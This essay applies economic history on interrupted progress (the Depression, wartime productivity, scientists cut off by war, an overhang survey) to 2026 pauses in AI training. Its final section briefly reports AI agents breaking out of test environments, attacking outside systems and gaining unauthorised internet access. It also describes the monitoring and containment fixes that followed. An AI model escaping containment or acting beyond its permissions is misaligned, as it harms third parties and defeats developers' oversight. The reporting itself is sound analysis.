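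Field's ranking of the decades is disputed. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, make a larger allowance for rising education, since a better-educated worker can produce more with the same technology. They estimate that total factor productivity grew by 1.9% a year from 1929 to 1941, 2.0% from 1948 to 1960 and 2.2% from 1960 to 1973, so the 1930s no longer rank first. But productivity growth still sped up during the Depression on their figures, since they put average growth from 1899 to 1941 at 1.3% a year, which implies only about 1.1% a year before 1929.

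Productivity growth is also a delayed measure of discovery. Factory owners in the 1930s were still adopting electric motors that engineers had developed decades earlier, and Field argues that much of the growth of the 1950s and 1960s came from inventions of the 1930s. If researchers had stopped work in 1929, productivity might have kept rising for years as firms adopted existing inventions. The damage would have appeared later and been hard to trace to the halt.

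### What the war did to productivity

Many economists have credited the Second World War with the prosperity that followed. Robert Gordon argued in 2016 that mobilisation between 1942 and 1945 laid the foundations for postwar growth, because American firms learned so much from mass-producing ships and aircraft. Field disagrees, and thinks the war interrupted a period of rapid improvement.

Field's main evidence comes from manufacturing, where the benefits of war production should be easiest to find. According to *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023), total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. Over the whole period from 1941 to 1948, it fell by 1.4% a year.

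By these figures, manufacturing productivity was about 9% lower in 1948 than in 1941. At its prewar growth rate, it would have been 24% higher than in 1941, so it ended up 27% below that path. The prewar rate was unusually fast, though, and may not have been sustainable. If productivity would otherwise have grown by 1.5% a year, the shortfall was 18%. From 1945 to 1948 productivity rose by about 3.5% a year, only slightly faster than before the war, even though firms were returning to products they already knew how to make.

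Field attributes the fall to the sudden change in what factories produced. A company that had spent twenty years learning to make cars had to make bombers instead. Its workers learned quickly, but most of what they learned applied only to bombers, and bomber production stopped soon after the war or even before it ended. Shortages made the fall worse. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off 97% of America's natural rubber, and firms that feared running out of materials hoarded them, which left other factories idle.

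Wartime productivity is very hard to measure, as Field (2025) acknowledges in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*. The B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. Suppose a factory makes 100 B-24s one year and 50 B-29s the next, with the same workers and machines. If each B-29 is worth three B-24s, output has risen by 50%. If the higher price is pure inflation, output has halved. The army was the only buyer, so there is no market price to show which figure is closer to the truth. Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids most of this problem, because in both years factories mostly made goods for civilians.

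Another possible objection is that Field counts the factories the government built during the war as manufacturing capital, which makes the 1948 stock about 32% larger. If many of them were useless for civilian production, he has overstated the capital available and so understated productivity. But even if we leave all government-owned plants out of both years, his method still shows manufacturing productivity falling by about 0.5% a year, so the usefulness of those plants affects only the size of the decline.

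The wider economy did better. *The Impact of the Second World War on U.S. Productivity Growth* (Field, 2008) finds that total factor productivity outside farming grew more slowly between 1941 and 1948 than before or after, but it still grew. Growth may have sped up after 1948 because firms were making up for wartime neglect of civilian technology, or because wartime research was raising productivity, as Gordon's view would suggest. One country's experience of one war isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

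### Scientists cut off from one another

Studies of individual scientists avoid some of these problems because they can compare people affected differently by an interruption. Iaria and colleagues examined what happened when the First World War divided the scientific world. Journals from enemy countries arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues, so the separation continued into the 1920s.

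In both camps, the share of citations that went to recent research from the other side fell by about 85%. Citations to the other side's prewar research did not fall disproportionately, as they should have if scientists were avoiding enemy work out of patriotism. This suggests that scientists didn't know about the newer research.

Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had depended on the best foreign research with those who had depended on domestic research. American biochemists had relied heavily on work from Germany and its allies, while American biologists had not. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents, such as "isotope" and "magnetron".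 The losses were largest among the most productive scientists.

The war's many other disruptions to science are unlikely to explain the difference. The result held when the researchers compared scientists in the same field and camp, and when they left out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons. Scientists who had relied on foreign research also did not die in greater numbers.

A 30% fall that lasted twelve years would mean each scientist lost the equivalent of 3.6 years' work. That is a large loss from being cut off from only part of the world's knowledge, and it supports the idea that new discoveries depend on recent ones. The loss to the whole world is harder to estimate, because German scientists were still making discoveries that Americans could read about later, and the comparison doesn't count discoveries that someone else made instead. If a halt stopped research on both sides,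 there would be no backlog of unread papers to catch up on.

### Losing people and losing buildings

From 1933 Germany's Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from the universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many of their scientists and others lost none, and the bombing damage was just as uneven. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how the two kinds of loss affected the research that departments published.

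| Loss to a department | Fall in research output at first | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its scientific talent | 0.2 standard deviations | Still lower |
| 10% of its buildings and equipment | 0.05 standard deviations | No lasting fall |

Losing scientists reduced a department's output about four times as much as losing the same proportion of its buildings. Departments eventually recovered from the bombing but not from the loss of their scientists. Leading scientists train students and attract other good researchers, so a department that loses them also loses the people they would have drawn in.

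The result is a limited guide to the technology frontier for two reasons. Science in the 1930s relied much less on expensive equipment than many fields do now, so losing buildings might matter more today. And many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain or the United States, so other countries gained part of what the German departments lost, just as other ports gained some of the business that Kobe lost after its earthquake.

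Increases in research can last too. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the American agency that paid for wartime research on radar, penicillin and many other technologies. They reported in 2023 that places where the agency had funded more inventions produced more patents, and more high-technology firms and jobs, until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted towards the technologies the agency had supported.

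This finding and Field's can both be true because they concern different activities. Factory workers' skill at building bombers lost its value when the orders stopped, whereas radar research had other uses and left behind groups of experts who attracted more experts. If a temporary increase in research can change where and what people invent for thirty years, a temporary halt may also have lasting effects. Gross and Sampat's evidence doesn't establish that, however, because the places that gained may have drawn researchers away from other places.

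### A search through hundreds of technologies

In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger took a more direct approach and looked for technologies that had caught up after a halt. He published the results in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop. He used several hundred graphs, drawn from 21 detailed case studies and a database with 135 entries, most of which record a technology's cost and production over time.

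He first looked for a clear trend, a pause, and then a burst of progress that returned to the old trend. He then counted a case as overhang only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a ban, had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the later burst. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. John Cobb drove at about 370 miles per hour in 1939, before the war stopped further attempts. He raised the record to 394 in 1947, but there was little further progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car reached 407. Two years later the record was just over 600. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, so an important input had improved while the record stood nearly still, but private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958. Even at just over 600, the record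 did not quite reach its trend from the 1920s and 1930s, and the rapid gains soon ended.

The war explains only the first part of this pause. For most of the time between 1947 and 1963, drivers were free to try for the record but lacked a suitable engine and had little money. If fast cars had been as valuable as fast aircraft, someone would probably have put a jet engine in one much sooner.

Optical fibre looks more like the expected pattern. The capacity of fibre links grew steadily, stalled, and then rose quickly back to its old trend. But the delay came from the technology itself, because the next generation of fibre systems needed three changes to work together, while most earlier generations needed only one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and then found a better one. AI Impacts did not count either case as overhang, because no outside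 event had stopped progress.

The bans considered here give no clear example of a technology making up lost time. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while factories in general became much more efficient and other countries kept brewing and distilling. There are no comparable prices from before and after the ban to show whether this progress made alcohol suddenly cheaper once it was legal. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a large fall in cost. In 1974 biologists agreed to suspend experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the following year under strict guidelines, so they were less free than before the pause.

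AI Impacts concludes that after a halt, progress is less likely to catch up than to resume at its old speed or a slower one. It suggests that governments rarely lift bans completely and that investors and skilled workers move elsewhere. A halt may also slow improvement in the technology's inputs if it removes an important source of demand for them. This did not happen to jet engines, because racing cars were a negligible part of their market.

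### What the search could have missed

Readers of the survey objected that some of its examples support the idea of overhang. One argued that the cause of a pause shouldn't matter. If fibre makers could advance quickly after solving a technical problem, because other parts of the technology were ready, a field might do the same after a ban ended. The point about how progress speeds up is fair, but a ban also drives away people and money, which a technical problem doesn't necessarily do.

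Another objection concerned nuclear power. Tighter safety rules raised the cost of American reactors from the late 1960s, and AI Impacts notes that even the industry's supporters expect looser rules to cut costs only about tenfold, back to their 1960s level. A full return to the old trend would make reactors about a million times cheaper. But that trend is based only on data from 1963 to 1966, and the cost of steel and concrete alone would have ended it long ago. A reader replied that engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. If the rules changed, progress might be slow at first, while the industry trained new workers, and then unusually fast. The supporters' expectations remain untested because the rules are still in place.

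A third reader suggested warships as a case. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the building of battleships, and after the limits lapsed in 1936 the United States built an enormous fleet, including more than 100 aircraft carriers. Aircraft had improved greatly in the meantime. Heninger found the data too poor to use. The figures for fleet size mixed warships with supply vessels and seemed at some points to be wrong by a factor of ten. The number of ships also depends mainly on whether a country is at war, so it is a poor measure of how fast naval technology was improving.

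The more serious difficulty is that outside interruptions are rare, and a technology that never stopped can't show what happens after a halt. AI Impacts does not report how many of its several hundred graphs include a pause that had an outside cause and later ended. If there were five such pauses and no technology caught up afterwards, the true chance of catching up could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence, compared with about 1.5% if there were 200.

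The search also looked for cases by the shape of their graphs, so it was more likely to find sudden changes than gradual ones. After a five-year halt in the earlier example from Jones's growth model, knowledge grew by 1.6% a year instead of 1.33%. This catch-up growth would be hard to notice on a graph with ordinary year-to-year variation. Many of the case studies record only the best performance so far, so the line is flat whenever nobody breaks a record. A real halt can therefore look like an ordinary gap between records.

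Missing data could bias the result in either direction. If people abandon a technology after a halt, they may also stop recording its progress, so the surviving graphs would make recovery look more common than it is. But a government can also stop a technology before it has a clear trend. A later burst of progress then can't be measured against that trend, so some recoveries may go uncounted.

One reader pointed out that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend more on computing power, which could keep getting cheaper during a halt. If so, most of the graphs come from fields where we would expect little overhang. The survey is reasonable evidence that technologies in general rarely catch up quickly, but much weaker evidence about a technology whose main input keeps improving during a halt.

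A better test would start with a list of interruptions, chosen without looking at what happened next, and then measure progress after each one. It could also include the expiry of important patents, which another reader suggested because it can make an input suddenly cheaper on a date known in advance.

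## What does this suggest about interruptions to AI progress?

Economic history suggests that AI developers could make up some of the progress lost during a halt if chips kept improving and researchers kept working, but little of it if chip development and research also stopped worldwide. This is tentative because even the closest economic cases differ from AI in important ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, but those pauses were too short and limited to settle the question.

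### Does progress catch up or just resume?

In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman describes two rival views of what happens after a pause. In the first, capabilities follow a path set by underlying inputs such as computing power, so a laboratory that resumes work soon returns to trend. In the second, progress continues at its old speed from where it stopped, so a one-year pause makes everything afterwards a year late, which is a level loss. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not know where.

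Suppose a laboratory trains one large model a year, each with four times as much computing power as the last, and a ban then stops it from training any for two years. Without the ban, its next three models would have used 4, 16 and 64 times as much as its latest one. If companies kept building data centres during the ban, the laboratory could train the 64-times model as soon as the ban ended and return to its old path. If it had to learn from each model before training the next, it would have to start with the 4-times model and would stay two years behind.

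The disagreement is partly about how much developers learn from large training runs. Stein-Perlman expected a run of 10²⁸ calculations to go better if the laboratory had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he couldn't say how much better. He suggested asking how good GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, computing power explains most of the progress between those years, and developers could quickly make up for a pause in large runs. If it would have been much worse, better methods and experience were also essential, and a pause could interrupt the development of both.

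AI progress also helps produce more AI progress. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, generate useful data and speed up programming. A pause weakens all of these, so Stein-Perlman thought a full catch-up was even less realistic than it first appeared.

Limits on computing power could have the opposite effect if they led researchers to find more efficient methods, which might work even better once the limits ended. Stein-Perlman doubted this because laboratories already have good reasons to look for such methods. But the possibility is hard to dismiss, because researchers who expect four times as much computing power next year may look for different improvements from those who expect no increase.

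Even a laboratory that could catch up would do so quickly only if the restriction ended suddenly, for example because a law expired, a court overturned it or a government lifted it out of fear of a foreign rival. If the government in the earlier example instead let the largest training run grow eightfold a year, the laboratory would need four years to return to its old path.

Later work has not settled the argument. Heninger's survey of other technologies found little sign of catch-up, but few of them had a main input that kept improving during a halt. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies much more catch-up. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the forecasting model's median estimate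 that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which means developers would make up about 95% of the lost time. Lifland thinks the delay would be slightly longer. The estimate also assumes that other research continues, and it is based on the forecasting model's assumptions rather than on what happened after a real pause.

### What stops, and who stops it?

Both views could be right about different interruptions. The next table matches four kinds of halt with the nearest economic case.

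| What stops | What can keep improving | Nearest economic case | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips, data centres and small-scale research | A slump in which firms adopt fewer inventions but researchers keep making them | Developers also learn from the runs themselves |
| Research | Chips and data centres | The division of science during the First World War | Computing power may matter more to AI than equipment did to science then |
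| Investment in chips and data centres | Methods | A financial crisis | Chips become outdated much faster than buildings |
| Everything | Nothing | A long war | A halt destroys nothing and kills nobody |

Developers have the best chance of catching up if only large training runs stop. In Anzoategui and colleagues' account of the financial crisis, firms were slow to adopt new inventions, and the resulting backlog left room for faster growth later. AI researchers could similarly test ideas on small models during a halt and apply them to a large one when it ended. But some methods that work on small models will fail on large ones, and researchers would find out which only after the restart.

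Recovery from a halt in research depends more on people. In Jones's growth model, the delay shrinks only if research effort returns immediately to its old path, so AI researchers would have to be willing to come back. German university departments recovered from bombing but not from the loss of their scientists. A ban that drove researchers into other careers could therefore do more lasting harm than one that left data centres idle.

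A complete halt to AI development is more like a period of zero growth than a recession. War is a poor comparison because it lowers output immediately, while people can go on using existing AI models after development stops. The initial loss from a halt is therefore smaller, but there are also no quick gains afterward from putting idle workers and machines back to work.

The chance of recovery also depends on how many countries and companies stop. If only one laboratory stops, it can later hire its rivals' staff and learn from their products, much as West Germany and Japan learned from American firms. It may find this harder than they did, because AI companies keep many of their methods secret. It could also lose customers permanently, as the port of Kobe did after its earthquake. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind technically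 and commercially without achieving its wider safety aims.

A country that stopped alone could copy from abroad in the same way, although some of its researchers might have emigrated. After a worldwide halt, there would be nobody to copy, so catching up would depend on better chips or extra research.

### A six-month halt in points and months

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. According to its article *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If an interruption kept that score flat for six months, the score would be about 7.5 points lower when work resumed than it would have been without the interruption.

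| Outcome | Growth after the halt | Gap at restart | Gap 1 year later | Gap 2 years later | Delay 2 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast return to trend | 30 points a year, then 15 | 7.5 | none | none | none |
| Slow return to trend | 20 points a year, then 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 | none | none |
| Level loss | 15 points a year | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6 months |
| Growth loss | 12 points a year | 7.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 11 months |

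If an economy that normally grows 2% a year stops growing for six months, its output ends up 1% below its path. Economists could easily miss a gap that small, because GDP forecasts are often wrong by more than that. A six-month pause in AI progress would leave the best systems 7.5 points below their path, which would be easier to notice. With a level loss, the delay is six months in both cases.

Applying the percentages from earlier crises to AI would therefore be a mistake. The average loss after a banking crisis, about 10%, puts an economy that grows 2% a year more than five years behind. Five years of AI progress would be 75 points on the index. The economic evidence doesn't imply that an AI crisis would cause a loss that large. It is more useful for judging whether a gap is likely to close, stay the same or widen.

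Even that would be hard to see for a year or two. The best score rises in steps as companies release new models. If a new model raises it every three months, the average step is almost 4 points. One year after the restart, scores under a level loss and a growth loss would differ by only 3 points, so one slightly early or late release could hide the difference.

### If investment in AI collapsed

Of all these interruptions, a collapse in AI investment would be most like a financial crisis. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes two earlier booms that ended this way. American railway companies borrowed heavily to build new lines until they could no longer sell all their bonds. Many went bankrupt and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, and the panic of 1873 followed. When the dot-com boom ended, share prices collapsed and many internet companies failed, but firms such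 as Google later found ways to make money from the technology.

EconoFact also sets out several ways in which the AI boom could end, and they have different implications for progress:

- AI could fall short of expectations. Progress would then have slowed before investors left, so the collapse would not be the main cause of the slowdown. Economists face the same problem when they try to work out how much damage banking crises do.
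- AI could keep improving while competition held down profits. Laboratories would then lose the money for their next models even though further progress was possible.
- A few companies could win while many others failed. Staff and equipment could move to the winners, and progress might hardly slow.

A collapse in investment could cause a longer delay than a ban on training. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year, and companies retire a fifth of their existing chips each year. If they buy no new chips for two years, computing power falls from 100 to 64 instead of rising to 400. Once it starts doubling again, it takes another 2.6 years to reach 400. The delay is longer than the two-year halt because chips wore out or became obsolete and weren't replaced. If a two-year ban stopped only large training runs and companies kept buying chips, laboratories would have the full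 400 when it ended.

The example may be too pessimistic, because chip designers could keep working during the slump, and companies would get more computing power for their money when they started buying again. But chip designers depend on sales to AI companies, so the slump could slow their work too. Investment usually stays low for years after a banking crisis, and if AI investment did the same, the result would be a lasting loss and perhaps slower growth.

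Much would depend on who lost money. If shareholders bore most of the losses, as in the dot-com crash, banks could keep lending to the surviving companies. If banks had lent heavily for data centres and the borrowers could not repay, the damage could spread to firms unrelated to AI. Investors were still eager to buy in November 2026, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial share sale in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

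### The pauses of 2026

The pauses began after AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their test environments and attacked outside computer systems. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, in the summer | Training resumed under tighter controls |
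| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs continued |
| Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Several weeks, in the summer | Other training continued |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, from 20 September | Both resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research continued |

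Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's pauses in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that much of the work on Astra, the company's most advanced model at the time, was still suspended on 18 August. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* gives the date when the largest run went ahead. Anthropic's summer pause also followed unauthorised actions by its agents, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

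OpenAI stopped training again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. It resumed training after fixing the flaws they found.

Anthropic's later delay did not follow a particular incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. More than 100 technical employees are moving from capabilities work to projects that include alignment. UA.News adds that smaller-scale research will make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it, and that Anthropic will extend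 the delay if security has not improved enough by January.

Anthropic's pause isn't over as of early December, so nobody can say yet whether the company will catch up. OpenAI's pauses are over, but they were too short to have a visible effect. At 15 points a year, the best score on Epoch's index rises by about half a point in 11 days or two weeks and by 1.7 points in six weeks. Even if the companies never made up any of that time, they would lose less than half the average step between new models in the earlier example.

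The effects of a pause in training also take time to reach the public. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November. Those releases don't show that the delay was harmless, because the delayed model would not have been ready by then anyway.

Outsiders also cannot establish what the companies would have done without the pauses. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training. If so, the true delay is shorter than six weeks. Anthropic also reported the delay to investors, which is some evidence that it is real, because a false statement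 in a share prospectus carries legal risks. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's estimate of two or three days, because a company can lose much of its lead over its rivals to a short delay that barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

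An earlier decision by Anthropic is better evidence of how a delay affects a company's lead over competitors. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But the estimate is Amodei's own, and Anthropic delayed the model's release, not its training, so its researchers could still learn from it.

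The safeguards that companies added during the pauses may have a larger effect than the lost weeks. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it covers. If computing power doubles every year, 20% is about three months' growth. The delay to overall progress would be shorter than three months, because the monitoring covers only some of OpenAI's computing, but it would last as long as the monitoring does. Moving researchers to safety work could also have a lasting effect. In both cases, the companies might resume training on schedule and still be behind their old path.

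### When AI speeds up its own research

Growth statistics come from economies in which people do the research, but AI already does some AI research, and its share may grow. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without AI's help.

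If better AI makes research faster, progress can accelerate, and the apparent effect of a halt then depends on how we measure it. Suppose capabilities would rise by 15 index points in the coming year, and each later year's gain would be 50% larger than the previous year's. The next table shows the effect of stopping all progress for the first year, including improvements in chips.

| Years after the halt begins | Points gained without the halt | Points gained with it | Gap | Delay |
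|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 1 year |
| 2 | 37.5 | 15 | 22.5 | 1 year |
| 3 | 71.3 | 37.5 | 33.8 | 1 year |
| 4 | 121.9 | 71.3 | 50.6 | 1 year |

Progress resumes at the speed it had when it stopped and then accelerates as it would have without the halt, so every milestone arrives exactly one year late. The gap in points still keeps widening, as it does after a growth loss. The delay would be shorter than a year if chips had improved during the halt, and longer if researchers had left the field.

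Amodei has proposed a more selective interruption, a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, and he wants American law to require 60 to 90 days. How much this delays research depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. Suppose research goes 1.8 times as fast with the old model as it would with people alone, and twice as fast with the new one. A 14-day wait would then delay research by a tenth of that time, or 1.4 days. If the speeds were 5 and 10 times, the delay would be half of it, or 7 days. The same rule therefore slows progress more as AI takes over more of the research.

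Lifland gives estimates for both versions, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. The delay grows between the two milestones because the rule applies again to each new model. In Jones's growth model, by contrast, the delay from a single halt fades if human research effort keeps growing. The economic evidence for gradual catch-up is therefore a poor guide to a period in which AI does most of the research.

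### Could a slowdown gain "an extra year or two"?

In September 2026, Amodei wrote of slowing AI development to gain "an extra year or two". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, but wants companies to slow down enough to develop the next models safely.

Catching up would partly defeat this purpose. If developers stop for six months and then catch up to their old trend, safety researchers get six extra months to study today's models but no extra time before later ones arrive. Those later models would also follow one another more quickly. Stein-Perlman argues that time is most valuable shortly before very dangerous models appear, because researchers then have more capable systems to study and a clearer idea of the risks. On that argument, steady, slower progress is better than a halt followed by rapid catch-up.

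The slowdown would have to be large to gain a year or two. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is 30 index points away, which would take two years at the current rate of 15 points a year. To gain one year, companies would have to slow to 10 points a year, and to gain two they would have to slow to 7.5. If that level were only 15 points away, gaining two years would mean slowing to 5 points a year. On Lifland's estimates, even a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would gain less than half a year.

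A slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough if other countries carried on. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, even a complete American halt would delay the world's most advanced AI by no more than 6 to 12 months. The delay would be longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American models.

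Amodei's earlier essay proposed coordinating internationally with China while continuing to limit exports to it. Lifland thinks Amodei's latest essay relies too heavily on a slowdown within the United States. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and that the United States should therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.
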